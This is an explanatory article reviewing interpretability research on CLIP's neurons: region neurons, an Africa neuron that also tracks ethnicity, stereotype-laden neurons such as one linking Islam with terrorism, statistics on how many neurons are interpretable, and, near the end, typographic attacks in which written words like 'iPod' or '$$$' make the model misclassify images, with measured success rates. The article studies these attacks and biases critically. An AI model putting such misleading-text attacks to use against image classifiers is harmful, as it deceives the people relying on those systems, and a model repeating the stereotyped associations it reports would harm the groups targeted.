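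Counting the region neurons required some judgement. The researchers made a list of place names, currencies and words for nationalities, then checked the five rendered words that most activated each neuron. In RN50x4, all five were on the list for 64 of the 2,560 neurons, or 2.5%. This test misses neurons that respond to indirect clues, such as "hockey" for Canada or "volkswagen" for Germany, so the team grouped the neurons by how many of their five words were geographic and estimated how many in each group were region neurons. A fairly strict definition gave about 4% of all neurons, or roughly 100, and a generous one up to 8%.

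The two figures differ because of borderline cases. Some neurons are polysemantic, and a region is only one of their meanings. Others have a different main subject and respond weakly to a related place: an entrepreneurship neuron to California, a cold neuron to the Arctic, and an angel neuron to Los Angeles. A weak response to part of one map could be an accident, so the researchers recommend checking how the neuron responds to several maps and to the names of places in the region.

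The region neurons cover the world unevenly. RN50x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa, and the researchers had feared that a model trained on English captions would have less detail. But they estimated that only about 4% of its region neurons were for Africa, which has about 20% of the world's land. Some Western countries have their own neuron, or several for different areas. CLIP may still represent individual African countries through combinations of neurons, as it does with most people.

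### The "Ghana" neuron

The team studied one of the three Africa neurons in detail, using more than 400 labelled images. Of the words they tried, "Ghana" activated it most. They call it the East Africa neuron, but Ghana is in West Africa, so even this broad geographical label is doubtful. The researchers said they lacked the cultural knowledge to see how the three neurons differed, beyond responding to different country names and flags.

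The neuron responds most strongly to flags, country names and other clear national signs, such as maps, internet domains, mobile phone companies and television networks. Its medium responses are mostly related to ethnicity. It was the first neuron the team had studied closely in which the subject changed so distinctly between strong and medium responses. The mental illness neuron changes more gradually. It responds most to words such as "depression", "therapy" and "psycho", and more weakly to drugs and to sad or stressed faces.

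Goh and colleagues suggested that the neuron adds up evidence about where a picture comes from. A flag is rare but provides strong evidence, while almost any picture of a person provides some weak evidence through ethnicity. An invented collection of a million images, 20,000 of them connected with Africa, shows how this could work:

| | Images with an African flag | Images with a person of African descent |
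|---|---|---|
| Connected with Africa | 200 | 8,000 |
| Not connected with Africa | 10 | 49,000 |
| Share connected with Africa | 95% | 14% |

In this example, a random image has a 2% chance of being connected with Africa. A flag raises the chance to 95%, and a person of African descent raises it to 14%. A neuron whose response sensibly reflects the strength of the evidence should respond strongly to the flag and moderately to the person. But moderate responses would be about 270 times as common as strong ones, and 86% of them would come from images with no connection to Africa.

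The label "Africa" fits the neuron's strongest responses, but most of the time the neuron is active, it may be responding to how someone looks. An application that used this neuron to guess where photographs were taken would tend to place photographs of black people in Africa, wherever they were taken. Dataset examples alone would not have revealed this problem because they would mostly show flags and names.

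The neuron's lowest values, many of which come from images of military vehicles and handguns, are harder to explain. The researchers pointed out that Ghana ranks as more peaceful than most African countries and wondered whether CLIP had learned to treat weapons as evidence against Ghana. They did not test this idea. One other possible explanation is that captions for images of weapons name other countries more often.

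### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label can match all of a neuron's strong responses and still be wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes an imaginary neuron tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron responds only to the three pets.

| Proposed label | Activating images that fit the label | Images fitting the label that activate the neuron |
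|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% |

Someone who checks only the activating images can't tell whether "pet" or "animal" is the better label. (Oikarinen and colleagues call the first column recall and the second precision, the reverse of Goh and colleagues' usage, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron will be active.)

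The same problem applies to the Trump neuron. If over 90% of its strongest responses relate to Trump, at least as many would fit the label "American politics". "Trump" is the better label because photographs of other politicians activate the neuron less. For the Africa neurons, the researchers compared responses to the names of different countries, which suggested that each neuron covers a different area. Responses to names can't show whether "Africa" or "people of African descent" better describes how a neuron responds to photographs.

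CLIP's general United States neuron usually stays inactive when a narrower neuron, such as the one for the West Coast, responds to the image. A picture of Los Angeles, for example, may not activate it, although a European city's name does activate the Europe neuron. The label "United States" is reasonable for images that activate the neuron, but using the neuron to detect American scenes would miss many of them.

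Checking a label across all images is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that it costs about $600 per neuron and label, with three people rating every image. Raters' mistakes also matter more when the subject is rare. They found that online raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If five images in 1,000 show the subject, a rater with that error rate would wrongly mark about 130 of the others as showing it. To reduce the number of images needed, they used another model to guess which would be most informative, showed people more of those, and corrected the final score for the uneven sampling. This took about 30 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy. They tested the method on neurons in an ImageNet classifier, but it would suit CLIP's person and region neurons, whose subjects are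 also rare.

Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, retested ten neurons in the same layer of RN50x4 with new images, including the neurons for Trump and Australia. By default, each test compared a neuron's responses to 30 ordinary photographs of its subject with its responses to a set of other images. All ten neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly. This supports the original labels and suggests that the Trump neuron doesn't miss many clear photographs of him. However, Bocini chose the neurons partly because they were selective, and perfect separation from unrelated images doesn't show how a neuron responds to images closely associated with its subject.

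Bocini also generated abstract, psychedelic images that activated the Trump neuron more than any photograph did, and none of the people who saw them recognised Trump. Like the unrecognisable pictures Filan cited, these images show that the label "Trump" describes the neuron's response only to ordinary images. They don't contradict the recognisable feature visualizations in the CLIP study, because Bocini's method had fewer constraints.

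Even a neuron with a good label may carry several related meanings. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) studied the last layer of RN50x16, a larger CLIP model. After this layer, several attention heads combine information from different positions in the image. Each head weights those positions differently and converts a neuron's value in a different way into the final list of numbers that CLIP compares with a caption. Bu and Gandelsman tested whether a neuron's total contribution to that list always points in the same direction, as it would if the neuron added a single fixed meaning.

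Limiting each neuron to one direction reduced zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 70.7% to 66.9%, while allowing four directions per neuron brought it back to 70.0%. One direction therefore captures most, but not all, of what the neurons contribute to this task. For instance, a butterfly neuron had a path through one head that responded most to butterfly patterns on clothing. These patterns are still closely related to butterflies, so the neuron is not polysemantic in the way that InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron is. But some of the separate paths mixed unrelated subjects, so dividing neurons into smaller parts doesn't guarantee that each part responds to a single subject.

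### Neurons that contain stereotypes

Some associations are harmful. Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responds to pictures of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", and to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". Another neuron associates illegal immigration with Latin America. OpenAI reported a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas, repeating an error from earlier photo-tagging systems that the company called unacceptable.

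CLIP's association between Islam and terrorism extends beyond one neuron. To test this, the team rendered 10,000 English words as images and recorded how the whole layer responded to each. They subtracted the average response, which removes what all the images have in common, such as black letters on a white background, and then compared the words' responses by cosine similarity. "Terrorist" had a similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", the highest for any word that didn't contain "terror". Without subtracting the average, "terrorism" and "Muslim" score about 0.98, mostly because both are pictures of text.

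CLIP's final output shows related biases. *MultiModal Bias* (2023) compared images of different groups with pleasant and unpleasant phrases. CLIP associated Islam and Judaism with negative words much more often than it did Christianity and Buddhism, and it was biased against Arab, Chinese and Mexican people compared with Americans. The neurons found in 2021 therefore probably have a counterpart in the model's behaviour, though the comparison doesn't show that they cause these results.

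This association likely comes from the text that people write. A word embedding is a list of numbers for a word, learned from text so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) reports that in embeddings trained on two decades of *New York Times* articles, words related to Islam were consistently closer than words related to Christianity to words such as "bomb" and "violence". CLIP could have picked up the same association from the captions it learned from.

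The terrorism neuron counts as polysemantic rather than clean only if its subjects, Islam and terrorism, count as unrelated. They are different subjects, and a careful person would not use one concept for both. But if captions often mention them together, a single neuron for both can help CLIP match images with text. The neuron would then follow one real pattern in its training data, a stereotype linking the two.

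Such a neuron fits Olah's prediction, since people may well recognise its abstraction as their own. The fit is uncomfortable because the resemblance comes from copying a human prejudice.

A short label can leave out much of what a neuron responds to. OpenAI's announcement describes a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, while the research article describes a terrorism neuron that responds to the Middle East. If these are the same unit, its label depends on which association someone considers the main one. A person who read only "Middle East" in a list of labels would have no reason to suspect the association with terrorism.

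A neuron for a sensitive subject is not necessarily bad. CLIP has a "toxic" neuron that responds to hate speech and sexual content, and Goh and colleagues suggested that it might help the model match a hateful image with a caption that argues against it. They treated such neurons as warning signs of possible biases that researchers would not otherwise have looked for. For example, after finding a neuron that responds to children's toys, children's drawings and words such as "mom" and "dad", they wondered whether a child's drawing in the background could change how CLIP treats a parent.

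### Topics instead of concepts

The researchers prefer to compare these neurons to topics in a language model, and this comparison accounts for many of the findings. A topic has central examples but no sharp boundary. For example, an article about Trump is also partly about Pence, and less so about Ted Cruz. The Trump neuron's weaker response to Pence would be an error if the neuron represented a concept in the strict sense, but it is appropriate if the neuron measures how much an image has to do with Trump.

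The way OpenAI trained CLIP makes such topics likely. Models that learn from text tend to develop features for topics. Since CLIP's text and image halves are trained to produce matching outputs, either the text half had to lose its topic features or the image half had to develop visual versions of them. Goh and colleagues thought the second had happened and called it a kind of "inverse grounding", because researchers usually hope that images will help language models represent the physical world, whereas here language had made a vision model more abstract.

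Images of written words provide some evidence that CLIP's image encoder represents meaning. The nearest neighbours of "Jesus" include "Christ", "Bible" and "Gospel", much as in an ordinary word embedding. But the neighbours of "France" include "Francis" and "Pairs" as well as "Paris", so spelling also affects how the encoder represents words.

On this reading, the researchers' warning about the term "concept neuron" matters because the term suggests that a neuron is active exactly when its concept is present, which would make CLIP easy to interpret from a list of labels. A topic neuron with an obvious subject can still require someone to find out what else activates it, how strongly, and how often. That work took more than 400 labelled images for one Africa neuron, and RN50x4 has 2,560 neurons in this layer alone.

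## How many CLIP neurons were clean, and whether size mattered

Goh and colleagues addressed in a footnote whether neurons with a clear subject, such as the Trump neuron, are typical of CLIP's last convolutional layer or just its best examples. They checked 50 neurons from the layer and judged 38 of them (76%) interpretable. Nine (18%) were polysemantic, but each of their meanings made sense. The researchers could not yet explain the other three (6%).

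The footnote omits how the 50 neurons were chosen and how many came from each of the four CLIP models studied. If the sample was split evenly, it included 12 or 13 neurons from each model, far too few to compare the models.

### How precise the count is

If the 50 neurons were a random sample, the uncertainty is easy to calculate. The standard error, which measures how much a percentage would vary from one sample to the next, is

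√(0.76 × 0.24 / 50) ≈ 0.060

where 0.76 is the share of interpretable neurons, 0.24 is the share of all the others and 50 is the sample size. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 12 percentage points. It therefore runs from 64% to 88%, as Goh and colleagues reported.

For the three unexplained neurons, the same formula gives an interval that starts below zero. The Wilson interval, which suits small counts better, runs from 2% to 16%. In RN50x4's layer of 2,560 neurons, that would be from about 50 to more than 400 neurons the researchers could not explain.

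Even 64% is a majority, so the sample supports OpenAI's statement that most neurons in RN50x4 were "readily interpretable". Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) reported a different claim by Goh, that a majority of CLIP's neurons were multimodal. The count of 50 doesn't measure that, because a neuron that detects watermarks, for example, can be interpretable without being multimodal.

The interval also doesn't account for errors of judgement. The researchers who had discovered these neurons did the judging, and the footnote has no rule for when a neuron counts as interpretable. Their survey of the layer relied on each neuron's strongest responses, so the "Ghana" neuron would probably be counted as a clean Africa neuron even though it also responds, more weakly, to ethnicity.

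The interpretable share would fall to 66% if a stricter judge called five of the 38 neurons polysemantic, and rise to 94% if a more lenient one counted the nine polysemantic neurons as interpretable because each of their meanings was clear.

Estimates for language models vary even more. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative responses are counted separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI estimated that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to newer models and better tools, but adds that the exact share depends on how much weak responses count and on what counts as one thing.

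The 76% figure can't show whether CLIP's neurons are cleaner than an older model's, because Goh and colleagues did not score an earlier model. A fair comparison would need the same people to judge both models by the same rules. In Fortune (2021), Goh concluded only that the CLIP neurons were "maybe evidence" that networks are less incomprehensible than people might think. A high share of clear neurons in one model is enough to support that conclusion, but not the claim that larger models are more interpretable, which requires comparing at least two models.

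### How many neurons a comparison would need

Suppose that 76% of one model's neurons are interpretable and 66% of another's. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (called 80% power) and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of neurons they would need from each model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.76 × 0.24 + 0.66 × 0.34) / (0.76 − 0.66)² ≈ 320

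The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms and the 0.84 sets the power. The second bracket measures how much the two percentages vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, smaller gaps take many more neurons to detect. A gap of 5 points would take about 1,220 neurons from each model.

With 50 neurons from each model, researchers would detect the 10-point gap only about one time in five. They would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it were about 26 points, such as 76% against 50%. A sample of 320 neurons is an eighth of RN50x4's last layer, and someone would have to examine each neuron without knowing which model it came from.

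Cammarata recalls that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer seemed easy to interpret. A sample of 50 neurons from each model would be enough to distinguish "almost none" from CLIP's 76%. But the team didn't have faceted feature visualization when they first looked at InceptionV1, because they devised it later for CLIP. Cammarata now attributes the impression that InceptionV1's last layer was incoherent to weak tools as well as the model's architecture.

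### Conjoined neurons

CLIP's polysemantic neurons also looked different from InceptionV1's. InceptionV1 has polysemantic neurons that respond to things with no obvious connection, such as cats and cars, but the things a polysemantic CLIP neuron responds to often have one. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, another to actors and velociraptors, and a third to Christmas and the word "ass".

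Goh and colleagues called such neurons conjoined. Their meanings overlap superficially in one form, apparently spelling in these cases, but otherwise differ. For example, a neuron that responds to the letters "Phil" might also respond to photographs of Philadelphia and the Philippines, which look nothing alike.

A conjoined neuron falls between a neuron that detects a shared feature and one that responds independently to unrelated things, because the written words it responds to share letters but the photographs it responds to have nothing in common.

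Goh and colleagues suggested that the overlap could be left over from early in training, when the model couldn't yet tell the words apart. The model might also still confuse the words in some images, such as those with very large letters. Or sharing a neuron might be an efficient way to pack concepts, as the superposition hypothesis proposes.

These explanations have different implications for larger models. If packing is the reason, a layer with more neurons might separate the meanings. If the model misreads words, sharper images might help, and larger CLIP models do receive higher-resolution images. A leftover from early training might persist in a model of any size.

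The researchers had not ruled out coincidence, because each concept has many forms that could overlap with another's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two unrelated concepts each have 30 associated words, which gives 900 pairs. If each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking suspiciously similar, the chance that at least one does is 59%. So someone who looks for a link after seeing both meanings will often find one.

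Cammarata later watched neurons in other networks develop during training and concluded that such links are usually real. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and traces the idea to a "forgotten subsection" of the CLIP article. These observations make coincidence a less likely explanation for the CLIP neurons, but they aren't a direct test of those neurons.

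In language models too, the link between the concepts a neuron responds to can be visible only in what the neuron adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps the model name both John the Gospel writer and John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, by adding "John" to the output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Even apart from the difference in models, this is compatible with 18% of neurons in the CLIP sample being polysemantic, because a neuron can respond to Philadelphia in one image and to someone called Philip in another without ever contributing both meanings at once.

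Whatever causes conjoined neurons, predicting how CLIP behaves still requires knowing all of their meanings. The links between those meanings make them easier to find. A researcher who sees that a neuron responds to "Philadelphia" can try words with similar spellings, but one who sees that a neuron responds to cats would have no reason to try cars.

### CLIP models of different sizes

Radford and colleagues trained five convolutional CLIP models on the same 400 million captioned images, with 32 passes through the data for each model. The family therefore keeps the data fixed while size varies. Four of the models form a series:

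| Model | Computation, relative to RN50 | Neurons in last layer | Image width in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 1× | 2,048 | 224 |
| RN50x4 | about 4× | 2,560 | 288 |
| RN50x16 | about 16× | 3,072 | 384 |
| RN50x64 | about 64× | 4,096 | 448 |

The largest model uses 64 times as much computation as the smallest but has only twice as many neurons in its last layer. Under the superposition hypothesis, this layer would be more crowded in the largest model if it stored more than twice as many concepts there as the smallest.

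Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in CLIP models of every size. Every model they examined had a Trump neuron and an Australia neuron, but some seemed to have no UK neuron, and in those a Europe neuron seemed to cover the country instead. Some models had several Africa neurons, while others seemed to have one for the whole continent.

How often a place appears in the training data didn't fully explain these differences. The researchers suspected that there is more variation when a subject belongs to a natural larger group, as the UK belongs to Europe. Australia is both a country and a continent, so there may be fewer ways to split it or group it with other places.

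They thought that chance played a part in which region neurons formed, so a neuron's absence from one model can't be attributed to that model's size. An absence is also hard to interpret. A small model might merge the UK with the rest of Europe, while a large one might replace a UK neuron with several narrower ones. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes the same problem in language models. A small model may have one feature for text in capital letters, while a larger one may have separate neurons for acronyms, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. A researcher who looks only for a general "capitals" neuron might conclude that the larger model is worse.

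The article's only figures for several CLIP models concern geography. In RN50x4, 2.5% of neurons responded most strongly to five geographic words when words were shown as images. The article gives the share for the other models only as a range, 2% to 4%, so readers can't tell whether it rises with size. Even if it does, the cause might be that larger models recognize text more reliably. A neuron passes this test only if it responds to written words, so better text recognition could raise the share that pass without any increase in region neurons.

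Feature visualization was hard to get working on the largest models, so repeating the 50-neuron check on them could produce a lower score even if their neurons were just as clean.

Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in CLIP models of every size, but this isn't evidence that size produced them. Training on captions might produce these neurons at any size, or they might need a minimum size that even the smallest CLIP model exceeds. Either way, they would appear in every CLIP model. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to train a CLIP small enough to lack such neurons, or measure how common they are at each size, since a model in which 10% of neurons are multimodal and one in which 80% are would both count as having them.

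A blind count of clean neurons in RN50 and the fifth convolutional model, RN101, would better isolate the effect of depth, but the 2021 study didn't include one. Both models have 2,048 neurons in their last layer and take images 224 pixels wide, but RN101 has about twice as many blocks of layers. The only other listed difference is that RN101 condenses each image into 512 numbers instead of 1,024.

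### What else separates CLIP from InceptionV1

InceptionV1 and CLIP differ in so many ways that a comparison of their neurons can't isolate the effect of size.

| | InceptionV1 | CLIP RN50x4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1.28 million | 400 million |
| Training task | Choose one of 1,000 categories | Match images with captions |
| Architecture | Inception modules | Modified ResNet-50 |
| Parameters in the image network | About 6.8 million | About 87 million |
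| Neurons in the last convolutional layer | 1,024 | 2,560 |
| Image width in pixels | 224 | 288 |

RN50x4 has about 13 times as many parameters as Szegedy and colleagues list for InceptionV1, but it was trained on more than 300 times as many images. If scale explains its clearer neurons, the amount of training data is at least as plausible a cause as model size.

The content of the training images matters as well as their number. Radford and colleagues trained a CLIP ResNet-50 on about 15 million captioned photographs from YFCC100M, a public collection, and an identical network on an equally large sample of their own data. Linear probes trained on each network for a range of tasks had almost the same average accuracy, 65.5% for the YFCC network and 66.6% for the other. But the YFCC network was better at identifying bird species (47% compared with 35%) and worse at identifying car models (31%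 compared with 50%).

Radford and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how many relevant pictures each dataset contained, since photographers often take pictures of birds and flowers. Similarly, CLIP may have neurons for politicians and brands because so many of the internet images it was trained on show them, and a network of any size trained on such images may develop them too.

The networks trained on 15 million images could also help test Olah's suggestion that overfitting makes neurons confusing. Radford and colleagues did not consider overfitting a major concern with the full dataset because it was so large, but with 15 million images, overfitting made performance begin to level off by the end of training. Comparing one of these networks with the standard RN50 would keep the number of neurons fixed while cutting the data about 27-fold. If the neurons were much less clear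 in the network trained on less data, limited capacity couldn't be the reason, because both networks have the same capacity.

The training task is another possible cause. On one large set of videos, zero-shot CLIP was 14.5 percentage points more accurate at recognising actions than a classifier trained on the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50. Radford and colleagues suggested that captions had taught CLIP about verbs, whereas ImageNet's labels are all nouns. But they cautioned that the models in their action-recognition tests differed in architecture, data and computation, so they couldn't tell which design decisions were responsible. Comparisons between the neurons of CLIP and InceptionV1 have the same problem. Later studies partly addressed it by comparing CLIP with ImageNet networks of the same architecture, or by changing InceptionV1's architecture while keeping its training data.

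Goh and colleagues acknowledged that earlier models might contain undiscovered multimodal neurons, so CLIP may not have been the first to have them. They assumed that face-recognition models also have neurons for particular people, but thought CLIP's were unusual because they also respond to a person's name and cultural associations. A face-recognition model trained only on photographs of faces is unlikely to learn these responses, however large it is.

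### Why captions could make neurons more abstract

Goh and colleagues' explanation, inverse grounding, doesn't depend on model size. If CLIP's image half became abstract because it was trained to match a text half that represents topics, a small model trained on captions should have more abstract neurons than a large model trained only on ImageNet's categories.

Goh and colleagues also looked at the earlier version of CLIP that predicted captions word by word, and thought its features seemed "pretty similar". So training on captions may be enough to produce such features, whether the model has to match captions to images or write them.

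Predicting captions was also a much slower way to learn ImageNet's categories, so this version may have been weaker than a CLIP model with the same amount of training. Similar features in a weaker model would suggest that the kind of training matters more than the model's strength. This evidence is weak, though, because the researchers reported an impression rather than a count. The earlier version also learned from captioned images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the captions from that of the images.

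Inverse grounding explains CLIP's abstract concepts better than it explains its clean neurons. Feucht and Bau point out that CLIP has to extract high-level meaning from images to match them with captions, so we should expect abstract features. But Feucht was surprised that some of these features seem to be confined to a single neuron.

CLIP's loss doesn't require any single number in its final lists for images and captions to have a meaning of its own. The loss depends only on the angles between those lists, and rotating all the lists in the same way leaves the angles unchanged. The neurons in the last convolutional layer are different because the network sets each neuron's negative values to zero separately. This may make it useful for a concept to have its own neuron, but the CLIP study didn't test that. Goh and colleagues did find that individual neurons were easier to interpret than random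 directions, which are mixtures of many neurons. Bau and colleagues had found the same in AlexNet, a much weaker model trained without captions.

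## Tests of whether the neuron labels predict CLIP's behaviour

A label such as "finance" sums up the images that activate a neuron. If the label is right, it should also help predict how CLIP will respond to a new image. Goh and colleagues used their labels to explain how CLIP sorts photographs and recognises emotions, and then tried to make the model misclassify images by using written words.

### Three neurons per category

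To see how neurons contribute to classification, the researchers trained a linear probe to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but forced most of its weights to zero. Each class kept weights on three neurons on average, compared with 2,560 in an ordinary probe on RN50x4's last layer.

The sparse probe's five highest-scoring guesses included the correct class for 56.4% of the images (its top-5 accuracy), compared with 0.5% for five random guesses. Goh and colleagues acknowledged that the probe's accuracy was poor by modern standards, but were surprised to reach it with so few neurons.

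The neurons the probe relied on often had sensible labels. Bird neurons counted towards bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, and a neuron for stringed instruments counted towards violins and banjos. The groups roughly resembled the hierarchy of WordNet, the database from which ImageNet takes its classes, although nobody had given CLIP that hierarchy. Some groups were less conventional, such as one for classes connected with water. The researchers suggested that hierarchies like this might appear in all learning systems. But captions already contain words such as "bird" and "dog", so CLIP may have learned the groups from the captions.

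The 56.4% accuracy shows that single neurons carry a lot of information about ordinary categories. It is weaker evidence for the neuron labels, because training selected the neurons and their weights without using those labels, and the accuracy would be the same if every one were wrong. A more direct test would be to give someone only the neuron labels, ask them to choose three neurons for each class, and measure the accuracy of a probe that uses those neurons.

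Random mixtures of neurons, like those Bau and colleagues made in AlexNet, would be another useful comparison. An ordinary probe can undo the mixing, so it would work as well on the mixtures as on the original neurons. If the useful concepts are in individual neurons, a probe limited to three mixtures per class should do much worse than one limited to three neurons per class.

### How a caption gives each neuron a weight

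In zero-shot classification there is no trained probe, and the captions determine how much each neuron counts. Goh and colleagues approximated the score for an image and a caption as

score = x_imgᵀ W x_text / (‖x_img‖ ‖x_text‖)

where x_img is the list of neuron values in the last convolutional layer, x_text is the text half's list of numbers for the caption, and W is a fixed table of weights that connects the two. The double bars stand for the length of a list, treated as an arrow. The top of the fraction is bilinear: for a given caption it is a weighted sum of the neurons, and for a given image it is a weighted sum of the numbers in x_text.

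Multiplying W by x_text therefore gives one weight for each neuron. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the caption "I feel bored" gives a weight of 2 to a "relaxed" neuron, 3 to a "grumpy" neuron and 0 to all the others. Before the division by the lengths, an image that activates the "relaxed" neuron at 4 and the "grumpy" neuron at 1 scores 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11. If the "grumpy" activation were 3 instead, the score would be 17.

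The formula leaves out the attention step, which combines a neuron's values from different positions using weights that depend on the image. If the values are the same at every position, this step reduces to a fixed weighted sum plus a constant, which justifies the formula's simple form. The researchers called the approximation "somewhat extreme" but thought it captured the right structure. The approximation is least reliable for an image with different things in different places, such as an apple with a note stuck to it.

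The researchers also used the formula in the other direction, choosing a neuron and changing text step by step to find what matched it best. For a "shocked" neuron, the search produced a string starting with "omg!", and for a neuron that mainly responds to prisons, it produced phrases about inmates and corrections. This is a useful check because the labels came from images, including images of words, while the search used CLIP's text half. But the researchers said they cherry-picked the published phrases from a set of 28, so the examples can't show how often the search results match the labels.

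### Emotions as sums of neurons

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, but CLIP can still recognise many of the emotions those words describe. To find out how, Goh and colleagues put each word from a psychology list of emotions into three captions, such as "i am feeling bored". They calculated the neuron weights for each caption with the bilinear formula, then trained a sparse classifier to find the few neurons whose weights best distinguished one emotion from the others.

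| Emotion | Neurons that distinguish it |
|---|---|
| Bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| Jealous | success + grumpy |
| Surprised | celebration + shocked |
| Interested | question mark + heart |
| Inquisitive | question mark + shocked |
| Intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |

Some sums include neurons for objects or periods, such as a lightning neuron in "powerful" and a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012 in "embarrassed". Others contain stereotypes or accidental associations. "Confident" uses a neuron for overweight people, and "pressured" uses one for Asian culture. Someone who knew only that CLIP had a neuron for overweight people probably wouldn't guess that it affects how the model recognises confidence.

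To check the sums, the researchers raised the value of the neuron with the largest weight in each sum while the model processed a blank image. The score for the matching emotion word rose. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the neuron themselves. But they changed only one neuron per sum, so they didn't test whether "relaxed" and "grumpy" together produce "bored". A blank image is also nearly the same at every position, and the formula works best on such images.

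The published sums are simpler than CLIP's own calculation because the researchers manually removed neurons that respond to bigrams (pairs of neighbouring letters or words) from them. Those neurons make the sums harder to read, but predicting CLIP's scores would still require them.

The sums also depend on which emotions are on the list. A neuron that raised the score for every emotion equally would not help tell them apart, so the sparse classifier would drop it, however much it contributed to the scores. "Relaxed + grumpy" therefore describes how CLIP distinguishes boredom from the other emotions, which may account for only a small part of boredom's score. Such a sum is also easy to find convincing after reading the answer, but "relaxed + grumpy" might equally suggest "tired" or "sulky".

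When the researchers reduced the weights for all the emotion words to two factors, they roughly recovered two scales psychologists use, for how pleasant and how intense an emotion is. With seven factors, they nearly recovered a standard list of basic emotions, with a group related to affection in place of disgust. These patterns show that CLIP organises emotion words much as people do. They aren't strong evidence that the labels on the image neurons are right, because the weights come from captions and the organisation may come from CLIP's text half.

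### From finance neurons to typographic attacks

One of CLIP's neurons, which OpenAI labelled a finance neuron, responds to piggy banks and to pictures of the string "$$$". If this neuron contributes to the score for the class "piggy bank", then drawing dollar signs on a photograph of something else should raise that score. OpenAI tried this with a picture of a dog, and CLIP classified it as a piggy bank. OpenAI used the term "typographic attack" for putting a misleading word or symbol in an image to change how a model classifies it.

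A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this can work. Suppose the score for "poodle" is three times the value of a dog neuron, and the score for "piggy bank" is twice the value of the finance neuron.

| | Dog neuron | Finance neuron | "Poodle" score | "Piggy bank" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a poodle | 2 | 0 | **6** | 0 |
| Same photo with dollar signs | 2 | 4 | 6 | **8** |

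The dog neuron responds just as strongly as before, but the piggy bank now has a higher score.

The idea of typographic attacks came only partly from the labels. When the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, Alec Radford, who developed the model, proposed the attacks as a line of research. Chelsea Voss then tested them with linear probes and zero-shot classification.

In the best-known example, the researchers stuck a handwritten note saying "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple. Zero-shot CLIP classified the apple correctly without the note, but as an iPod with near certainty when the note was attached. Earlier attacks on image models had usually required a computer to calculate tiny changes to the pixels or design a special sticker. Goh and colleagues pointed out that even a six-year-old could carry out a typographic attack, though these attacks work only on models that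 respond to text.

### How often the attacks worked

The researchers automated the attack to measure how often it succeeds, which a few photographs can't show. They took 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, which models don't train on, and wrote the attack text on each one in the same eight places and in a consistent style. An attack succeeded if the target became the most likely class, unless the model had already assigned the image to that class. The figures below are for linear probes on RN50x4.

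| Target class | Text added | Pixels changed | Success rate | How the team found the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% | From a neuron |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% | From class names |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% | From a neuron |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% | From a neuron |

Before the researchers added any text, the model classified 74.2% of the images correctly. With 1,000 images, chance could shift each success rate by up to about three percentage points, so it does not explain the large differences between the words.

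The article also reports a 97% success rate for its most successful attacks in the automated tests, with around 7% of the pixels changed. It doesn't specify which text or type of classifier produced that rate, which is higher than the 95.4% for "trash" with a linear probe. Voss also tested zero-shot classification, so the 97% may come from those tests.

Some attacks in the table support the neuron labels more than others. The researchers found "shark", "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod" and "library" by searching ImageNet's class names for short words that worked as attacks. Someone who knew only that CLIP can read could have tried these words without looking at any neurons.

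"Meow" and the dollar signs are better tests because they don't name their targets. CLIP's ability to read wouldn't by itself lead anyone to expect that adding "meow" to a photograph of a bicycle would make CLIP label it a Siamese cat. The neurons' responses suggested it would, and it did for almost half of the images. The dollar signs worked on 36.4% of images, far more than anyone would expect from random mistakes among 1,000 classes.

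The most successful attack in the table came from a neuron that responds to waste containers, necklaces, and words such as "trash" and "garbage". The attack worked despite the neuron's response to necklaces, so a neuron can lead to an accurate prediction even if it responds to unrelated things. The researchers needed to know only one of its meanings.

However, the team looked for text that would work, so the success rates measure well-chosen attacks and may be much higher than the rate for an average word. A more demanding test of the labels would use many words chosen in advance. If the finance neuron causes the piggy bank attack, attacks using words that activate it more should succeed more often. The neuron also responds to "price" and "cheap", but the article doesn't report attacks with those words.

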